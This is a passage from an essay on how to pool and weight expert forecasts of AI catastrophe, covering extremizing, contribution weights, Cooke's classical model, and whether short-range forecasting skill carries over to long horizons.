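These methods also need a lot of data. In the earlier version of the study, one test used more than a million home loans, of which 8.5% had defaulted. Using that data to estimate the base rate and how the forecasting models overlapped, the method improved the average log score from −0.2347 to −0.2327. For an AI catastrophe, an aggregator would have to guess both the base rate and the overlap.

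### Pooling without a known starting probability

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, published in April 2026, analyzes what an aggregator can guarantee without knowing the baseline when two experts each have evidence about a hidden condition. In a medical example, a patient belongs to either a high-risk or a low-risk group, and the aggregator doesn't know the risk in either group or how common each group is.

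The proposed rule multiplies each expert's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results. For two experts, this is the same as averaging their log odds and extremizing the average away from 50% by a factor of 1.17. Forecasts of 2% and 10% average to 4.5% in log odds, while the rule gives 2.8%.

The guarantee limits the average squared gap between the rule's forecast and the forecast of someone who knows the whole set-up. This gap is at most 0.0255 if the experts' evidence is independent once the hidden condition is fixed. Simple averaging can have a gap of 0.0625, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. When the aggregator knows that the hidden condition fully determines the outcome, a similar rule with a weight of 0.517 lowers the limit to 0.0226. Not knowing what the conditions mean for the outcome raises the limit by only about 0.003.

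The guarantee is less useful for a catastrophe forecast than it sounds. A squared gap of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points, which is many times larger than the risk being forecast. The squared gap is also an average over everything the experts might have reported. If both experts started from 0.1% and found separate evidence that took them to 2% and 10%, the correct combined forecast would be 69%, but the rule would still give 2.8%. This error doesn't violate the guarantee, because experts who start from 0.1% would rarely find such evidence, but that is little reassurance to an aggregator who already has those two forecasts.

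Independent evidence is also essential. The paper proves that if the experts' evidence can overlap without restriction, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%. The results cover only two experts, so they don't provide an extremizing factor for a larger panel.

### When to extremize a catastrophe forecast

Extremizing is defensible when the panellists started from roughly the same probability, the aggregator can identify that probability, and each panellist has evidence that the others lack. Some questions related to AI catastrophe may meet these conditions. For example, an aggregator might ask specialists in several industries about the chance of a costly AI-enabled cyberattack next year. Past attacks would provide a shared starting probability, and each specialist would know about different weaknesses. The aggregator should use the forecasts they gave before any discussion,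 choose the extremizing factor in advance, and keep it well below the number of specialists.

The panel's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 meets none of these conditions well. Its members have probably read much of the same material, and they may disagree because they started from different probabilities or use different models of how AI will develop. Extremizing treats them as if they disagree because each holds a different part of the same body of evidence. If the panellists at 0.1% and 30% hold rival models, pushing their average away from a baseline doesn't make either model more likely to be right.

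For this question, it is better to leave d at 1. The formula b + d(m − b) gives the baseline a weight of 1 − d, so only d = 1 removes it from the estimate. This choice assumes that the evidence panel members hold separately warrants no adjustment, and the estimate could be too close to the baseline, whether above or below it. An aggregator who still wants to extremize should state the baseline and show the estimates that several other baselines would give, as in the table above.

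## Weighting forecasters by past accuracy

The geometric mean of odds counts every panellist equally. An aggregator who has reason to trust some of them more can give each forecaster a weight w, with the weights adding up to one:

pooled log odds = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

Doubling a forecaster's weight has the same effect as adding another panellist with the same answer. Doubling the weight of the two lowest forecasts therefore lowers the invented panel's combined forecast from 2.1% to 1.1%, and doubling the weight of the two highest raises it to 4.0%, just as adding the extra superforecasters and researchers did. Dropping all the other forecasts has a much larger effect, giving 0.22% if only the two lowest are kept and 18% if only the two highest are.

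If the panellists' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each person's error. Giving one panellist double weight therefore implies that their typical error, in log odds, is about 30% smaller than the others'. To justify this, an aggregator needs a record of the panellists' answers to questions that have resolved and a method for converting that record into weights.

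### Selecting the top performers

The bluntest method is to rank forecasters and keep only the best. The Good Judgment Project did this after each forecasting season of about nine months and over 100 questions, designating the top 2% as superforecasters. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this effectively gives the other 98% a weight of zero.

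Paal, in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, reports that superforecasters scored 30 to 40% better than forecasters in general. But the best extremized forecasts from small superforecaster teams beat the pooled forecast of all participants by only about 10%, presumably because averaging a large crowd's forecasts already removes much of the error that selecting accurate forecasters avoids.

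*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters didn't fall back towards the average in either of two successive years, as they would have if their rankings had been mostly luck. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

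These two figures don't fit together well. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about a quarter of the top 2% in the top 2% a year later. One likely reason is that the project put its superforecasters into elite teams, which may have helped them stay ahead. The correlation is therefore the better guide to how much of a person's score reflects lasting skill. By that measure, someone who scores two standard deviations better than average one year will score about 1.3 better the next, which is still a large advantage.

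### Contribution weights

A forecaster who always agrees with an accurate crowd gets excellent scores and adds nothing to it. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much worse the crowd would be without each person:

1. For each resolved question, average everyone's probabilities and score the average.
2. Leave one person out, then average and score again.
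3. Take the difference between the scores, and average it over all the questions that the person answered. This is the person's contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Weighting forecasters by how much each one improves the crowd's score mainly rewards people for being right when the others are wrong. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 30% and 70%, and it happens. Their average is 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. Without the person at 70%, the average would be 25% and the score 0.56, so that person improved it by 0.20. The person at 20% made it worse by 0.11. If the three had instead said 70%, 80% and 90%, the person at 90% would have improved the score by only 0.02.

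Budescu and Chen tested it on a website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events. They used the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and calculated the weights for each event from the other events. Here are their results, converted to Brier scores:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Equal weights for everyone with a positive contribution | 0.135 |
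| Equal weights for all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights from past scores, top performers only | 0.199 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights improved on equal weights by 28%, and more than half of that improvement came from choosing which forecasters to exclude. Weighting forecasters by their own past scores did worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen had expected past scores to be a poor guide, because on many questions nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so some of the high scores may have come from easy questions.

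Contribution weights also improved forecasts of 90 later events when Budescu and Chen set the weights using only events that had already resolved. The Brier score fell from 0.164 to 0.121, and the weighted forecast was better on 71 of the 90 events, but it was worse on the 16 economic questions (0.214 against 0.163). When they repeated the original test with a logarithmic score, the improvement shrank from 28% to 7%. That is discouraging for anyone pooling very small probabilities, because the log score, unlike the Brier score, is sensitive to large errors in them.

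Budescu and Chen also tested contribution weights on 13 years of professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth. For inflation, the weighted forecast was 7% better than a plain average. Averaging the six best contributors was 11% better, but using only one or two people was worse than using everyone. For growth, the weights made no significant difference, and even the weighted forecast was less accurate than giving every outcome the same probability.

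The same people forecast both inflation and growth, so this test also shows how much a good record on one indicates about the other. About 27% of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts of both, while 41% improved its forecasts of only one. If the two skills had been unrelated, about 50% would have improved only one. A good record on inflation was only a weak sign that someone would be useful on growth, even though economists routinely forecast both.

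### Cooke's classical model

Many experts have no forecasting record, so the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed creating one by testing them. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert's 95th percentile is the number they think the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

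The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, the true values should fall into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall into each range, q₁ to q₄ are the expected shares and n is the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

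2n × (s₁ ln(s₁/q₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/q₄)).

Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, explain that the score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This table shows two invented experts with ten seed questions each:

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
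|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only four times out of ten, and the accuracy score is more than 400 times lower.

Scoring calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also scores informativeness. This measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Informativeness usually varies much less than calibration, so narrow ranges can't make up for an overconfident expert's low calibration score.

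Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. To set the threshold, the analyst drops the least accurate expert, pools the rest, scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were a single expert, and repeats. The analyst then uses the threshold that gave the pool its best score. Having a threshold also discourages experts from misstating their beliefs to gain weight, because it makes the weight work like a proper scoring rule in the long run.

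Hanea and Nane call the Classical Model "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, but some check on experts seems necessary. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that, in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

### Testing the weights on other questions

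On the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies, and their combined score for accuracy and informativeness was on average 3.36 times as high. However, this comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the analyst used the same questions to set the weights and picked the threshold that does best on them.

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that performance weights were being tested on the same seed questions used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the new pool predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

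Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his model. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses, the weights are equal and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. Removing one of the tails gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the pooled chance of the removed tails drops to 32%. The test always shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the removed question. Cooke is right about the bias, but his example shows how far one question can move the weights, which is a problem for the method as well as for the test.

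Colson and Cooke tried to avoid the bias by removing more questions. They set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If they were no better than equal weights, the probability of a result at least that good would be about 0.001. The average advantage fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

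The smaller advantage came entirely from informativeness. On new questions, performance weights produced pooled ranges that were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. The product of these ratios is 1.5, close to the measured 1.44. An engineer who needs a usable range for a dam's strength may accept that trade. It is less attractive for forecasting a catastrophe, where overconfidence is one of the main concerns.

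The test is also limited because 17 of the 33 studies had only ten seed questions, so each split left two for testing. Results varied widely between studies: performance weights multiplied the combined score by 7.5 in one and cut it by more than half in another. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted where the weights would work. The best predictor was the accuracy of the panel's best expert, with a rank correlation of 0.50, which makes sense because performance weighting depends on having an accurate expert to weight more heavily.

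### Seed questions for the ice sheets

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used the classical model on a question outside the observed record. In 2018 they asked 22 experts how much the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and the largest possible losses depend on instabilities, such as collapsing ice cliffs, that ice-sheet models still represent poorly.

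The experts also answered 16 seed questions from glaciology. The organisers' briefing note gave an example from an earlier study by Bamber and Aspinall (2013), about how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/10. This question is close to the target in subject and form of answer, but it covers a single year of ordinary melting and snowfall, while the target extends almost three centuries ahead and includes processes that nobody has observed from start to finish. An expert could know exactly how uncertain recent measurements are and still misjudge whether the West Antarctic ice sheet will become unstable.

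Bamber and colleagues compare the method to weighting climate models by how well they reproduce 20th-century temperatures. The comparison is apt, and both methods have the same weakness, because good past performance is weaker evidence of future accuracy once the system starts to behave differently.

After the organisers set aside two people who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline, the other 20 experts' accuracy scores on the test ranged from 0.52 down to about 1 in 70 million. Eight experts passed the threshold of 0.01, and two of them received 58% of the weight. A stricter threshold would have given the pool its best score but kept only those two, so Bamber and colleagues chose the looser one to include more views.

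For 5°C of warming, the weighted panel's median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. The weights within the group of eight hardly affected this. Before the existing trend was added, the group's median was 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights. Excluding experts probably mattered more. In a simpler calculation that treated the ice sheets and the processes affecting them as independent, weighting all 20 experts equally gave a median of 81 cm, while the two best scorers gave 51 cm.

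No one can yet say which figure is closer. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed include an earlier ice-sheet panel with ten experts and 11 seed questions. Weighting those experts by performance looked more than twice as good as weighting them equally on the questions used to set the weights, but about 12% worse on questions held back for testing.

### When equal weights win

Weights estimated from a short record can make a combined forecast less accurate even when forecasters differ in skill. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, typically of 14 percentage points for the better one and 20 for the other, so that the variances are 0.02 and 0.04. A plain average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.015. Counting the better forecaster double lowers this to 0.0133, while counting the worse one double raises it to 0.020, an increase three times as large as the reduction.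 Doubling the weight of the forecaster with the better record therefore helps only if that person is the better forecaster more than 75% of the time.

In the long run, these two forecasters' Brier scores will differ by 0.02. On a single question, luck matters much more. If the difference between their scores typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next, the better forecaster will lead this often:

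| Resolved questions | Chance that the better forecaster leads | Doubling the leader's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | Worse than equal weights |
| 45 | 75% | About the same |
| 100 | 84% | Better |
| 400 | 98% | Better |

Even with the large skill gap in this example, it takes about 45 questions before weighting by past accuracy stops making the combined forecast worse than equal weighting would. This is why equal weighting is so hard to beat. It ignores real differences in skill, but it also avoids giving extra weight to forecasters who were only lucky.

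A seed question about a quantity can provide more information than a yes-or-no question, because the expert's percentiles describe a range of possible answers. Ten or so seed questions are still few, and Colson and Cooke note that removing one can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. The pooled result can be more stable than the individual scores. When Bamber and colleagues removed their 16 seed questions one at a time, the pool's accuracy score stayed between 0.29 and 0.66, a small change compared with the differences between experts.

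If the record is short, an aggregator can compromise by keeping the weights close to equal. In the invented panel, if the two forecasters with the lowest forecasts get a weight of 1.2 instead of 2 and the others get 1, the estimate only moves from 2.1% to 1.8%.

A longer record solves the noise problem, but its questions may still have little relevance to the event being forecast. Suppose again that superforecasters gave the panel's two lowest answers and AI safety researchers gave the two highest. If the aggregator sets the weights using geopolitical questions, the superforecasters will probably score better, and doubling their weight gives a combined forecast of 1.1%. Seed questions about technical details of AI systems might favour the researchers, and doubling their weight instead gives 4.0%. The choice of questions would change the answer almost fourfold, even if both tests were long,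 fair and well scored.

Neither test measures whether someone can tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 10% one. The weights are worth using only if the skill they reflect is relevant to the question. An aggregator who believes it is should say which record the weights come from and publish the equal-weight estimate next to the weighted one.

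## Does skill on short-range questions carry over?

Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in a review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy. An aggregator who gives superforecasters extra weight on a question about 2100 assumes that whatever made them accurate over six months will also make them accurate over seven decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds it unclear whether good calibration on short-range, precisely worded questions carries over to distant, loosely defined ones, such as when AI will match people at most kinds of mental work.

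### The case for and the case against

The case for transfer is that good forecasters have habits that don't depend on the subject. They look for comparable cases, change their minds in small steps and don't overreact to news. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to US interest rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the US central bank had not signalled a stop, and they were right. Someone with that discipline might also avoid overreacting to an alarming AI incident or a long quiet spell.

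Some of the arithmetic is also the same at every range. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use nuclear war as an example. If the chance is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one war in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A forecaster who has learned to compound risks over months can also do it over decades. For example, a 1% chance each year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

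The case against is that forecasters can score well on short-range questions by betting on no change. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given quarter. A forecaster who says "no" every quarter is right 98% of the time. But by the formula above, the event has an 87% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. A forecaster who said "no" to the 25-year question out of habit, without doing this calculation, would be badly wrong. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) likewise argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

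Forecasters also learn from feedback. Someone who is overconfident about elections finds out within a year or two and can adjust, but overconfidence about human extinction, in either direction, can go uncorrected for a forecaster's whole life.

Both cases are probably partly right. A good record reflects general habits as well as a tendency to predict the status quo, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

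### The first resolved questions from the XPT

Researchers could use the XPT to examine whether skill carries over, because the same people answered its short-range and long-range questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. These 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

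The participants beat the public, but individually they did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Short-range questions are criticized for the same reason, so the criticism applies to this test too.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than expertise did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the average individual, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of individuals if scores followed a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

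The AI questions went differently from the rest. This table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
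| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, since all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected. Treating them as one test, with the average ratio, gives odds of less than 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view, compared with about 65 to 1 if the four ratios are multiplied as though the outcomes were independent.

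The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. The gap seems to me to reflect the two groups' general expectations about how fast the world changes more than a difference in skill, so which group is more accurate depends on the questions an organiser asks.

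### Why a correlation near zero settles little

In the XPT, forecasters' short-range accuracy did not correlate with their estimates of long-run risk. This is weaker evidence against skill carrying over than it sounds.

One problem is the small number of questions. In the earlier example of two forecasters with a large difference in skill, the better one would lead after 38 questions only about 73% of the time. Another problem is that nearly all the participants were good forecasters, which could make a real connection hard to detect. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and scoring, though height plainly matters in the general population.

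These problems can hide a real relationship. As a hypothetical example, suppose that forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of long-run risk across people in general. If the range of skill among XPT participants were half as wide, the correlation among them would be about 0.16. If luck also accounted for half the variation in their scores, the organisers would see a correlation of about 0.11. With the roughly 110 people who finished the tournament, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.1, so the organisers could easily have missed the relationship.

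Asking more questions wouldn't solve a deeper problem. The correlation is between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about the long-range risk, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate. If the available evidence supports a risk of 3% and skill carries over perfectly, good forecasters might answer between 1% and 9%, while bad forecasters range from 0.1% to 50%, with as many too low as too high. Accuracy would then have no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the good forecasters were much closer to 3%. Good forecasters would instead agree more with one another, but even that would be weak evidence of skill, since people who share habits and reading can agree on a mistake.

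More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Once these questions resolve, researchers can test whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### Old forecasts and a 25-year test

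Muehlhauser's main finding was that old long-range forecasts are very hard to learn from. He searched for forecasts from past decades that could be scored without waiting for new ones to resolve. When he found little, he commissioned a follow-up to an existing study.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but can't be checked. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources the study found had no figures for that year. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is excellent if they were 50% sure of each and terrible if they were 90% sure.

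Even a precise forecast with a probability attached may be too easy to reveal any skill, and older forecasting exercises seldom included a simple rule or a poll to compare the forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found no large, varied collection of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead that avoided these problems, though he thought Tetlock's work came closest.

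In an earlier project on political judgment, Tetlock asked participants some long-range questions, and by 2022 the 25-year forecasts could all be scored. Thirteen people forecast in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they worked or published on the topic. The 1988 group had four proliferation specialists, and the 1997 group had eleven, along with nine border specialists.

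| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On proliferation, the specialists were clearly better than the generalists. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Most of their advantage came from distinguishing the countries likely to proliferate from the unlikely ones. On borders, the two groups were about equally good, and accuracy declined with the time horizon two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation.

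Tetlock and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They expected specialists with useful knowledge to make better short-range forecasts and to lose accuracy more slowly as the range grew. This pattern is the best evidence that skill transfers over decades, and it is encouraging. But it comes from a comparison of only two topics, and it concerns subject knowledge, so it doesn't tell us whether a generalist who forecasts elections well can forecast something else well.

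The result also rests on few cases, since all the changes in nuclear status came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main significance test treats each country's forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate evidence, although Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 determined the outcome of several of them at once. Participants also had only about an hour for the whole list of countries.

For forecasting catastrophes, the study's design is a bigger limitation than its sample. Tetlock and colleagues chose events with a 25-year rate of change between 5% and 25%, which excludes anything unprecedented. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thought a risk was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 4% would both have answered zero.

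The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single catastrophe could have erased the skill they appeared to show over 25 years, and we can learn little about who judged its probability well from the fact that it didn't happen.

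Tetlock and colleagues suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers in their own field, since alarm makes their work look important. Forecasters overestimated proliferation, but specialists overestimated it less than generalists did. Border forecasts were too low on average, with little difference between the groups. These results don't support adjusting AI safety researchers' forecasts down to correct for professional alarm, though nuclear experts in the 1990s had a long history to study, which AI researchers lack.

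### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress resolve within months or years and at least concern the right technology. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with his own predictions and those of different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Things they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

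| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
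| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, and it was wrong by almost three decades. Knowing the subject did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Todd had argued publicly that AI might match humans by 2030, but he gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

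These misses don't count as many separate tests either. Todd traces much of his error to a single uncertainty. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. One correct guess about that trend would have looked like skill on half a dozen questions. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and most are about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have noticeably changed employment or economic growth by now.

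At least one forecast also expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a race to superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes about a year and a half. That error is smaller than most of those in the table, and the forecast came from people who are very worried about AI, so a supporter of the concerned camp could fairly cite it as evidence in their favor.

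In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a longer-range forecast, Kokotajlo's 2021 account of the following five years. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and AI agents, but he was mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, and neither happened as he described. Similarly, in *AI 2027* China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, which hasn't happened.

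Nardo's explanation is that a forecaster can get far on AI capabilities by extending straight lines on a logarithmic graph, but no such line exists for how a government will react. So one man's skill held up over five years within one subject but largely failed to carry over to a related one. A forecast of AI catastrophe needs skill in both, because it depends on what the systems can do and then on whether companies, voters and armies respond sensibly.

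### AI forecasters and the same question

AI systems now have track records on short-range questions too. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, poses yes-or-no questions to AI systems and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, built by Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute gave several caveats, mainly that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

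Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected to more than the age of the data. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April, it said that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time and without teams. The AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The questions that have resolved are also mostly short-range ones with plenty of data, which suit a machine. In July the company added that even some market questions are of this kind, such as whether that month would be the warmest July on record.

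Live competition provides partial evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but the two teams appear to be nearly equal on short-range questions.

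Good Judgment's other complaint is more relevant to catastrophes. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, and one older model, GPT-4.5, mostly repeated it (its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better, not even the superforecasters, though they and Cassi's system came closest.

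Dominus also looked at forecasts made without the market price. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the tools that competitors' systems use, scored 68.1 when they could see the price and 51.5 when they couldn't. Systems with good search tools would surely do better than 51.5. But on half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of zero or 100%, so it gave forecasters much of the answer. Nobody can supply a price that informative for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

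de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the machines' great advantage is research. In half an hour a model can do analysis that would take him a week, so it can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates where a person would have to fall back on judgment. He takes this as a reason to expect more from AI forecasters, and on ordinary questions he is probably right. On an unprecedented event the same account points the other way. The model can read every proposed reference class in minutes, and it still has to judge which one applies.

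Alexander treats the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question as the field's main open problem. His examples include conditional questions, on which AI models did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to score because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay from there many times. They can then measure the true probability of each outcome, including rare ones.

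Alexander's remaining example is AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one that September. One miss proves little, but it fits a run of misses in the same direction. AI forecasters that match superforecasters' accuracy seem to share their blind spots, so an aggregator can't use AI forecasts as an independent check on superforecasters' view of AI.

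### What weights this evidence supports

The right weight for a good short-range record depends on how strongly short-range skill correlates with skill on the question at hand. Suppose panellists' typical errors average 2 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between panellists. If an average panellist gets a weight of 1, one whose short-range record is two standard deviations better than average should get roughly the weights below. The last two columns apply these weights to the invented panel.

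| Correlation between the two skills | Weight | Estimate if the two lowest forecasters have the better record | Estimate if the two highest do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.8 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

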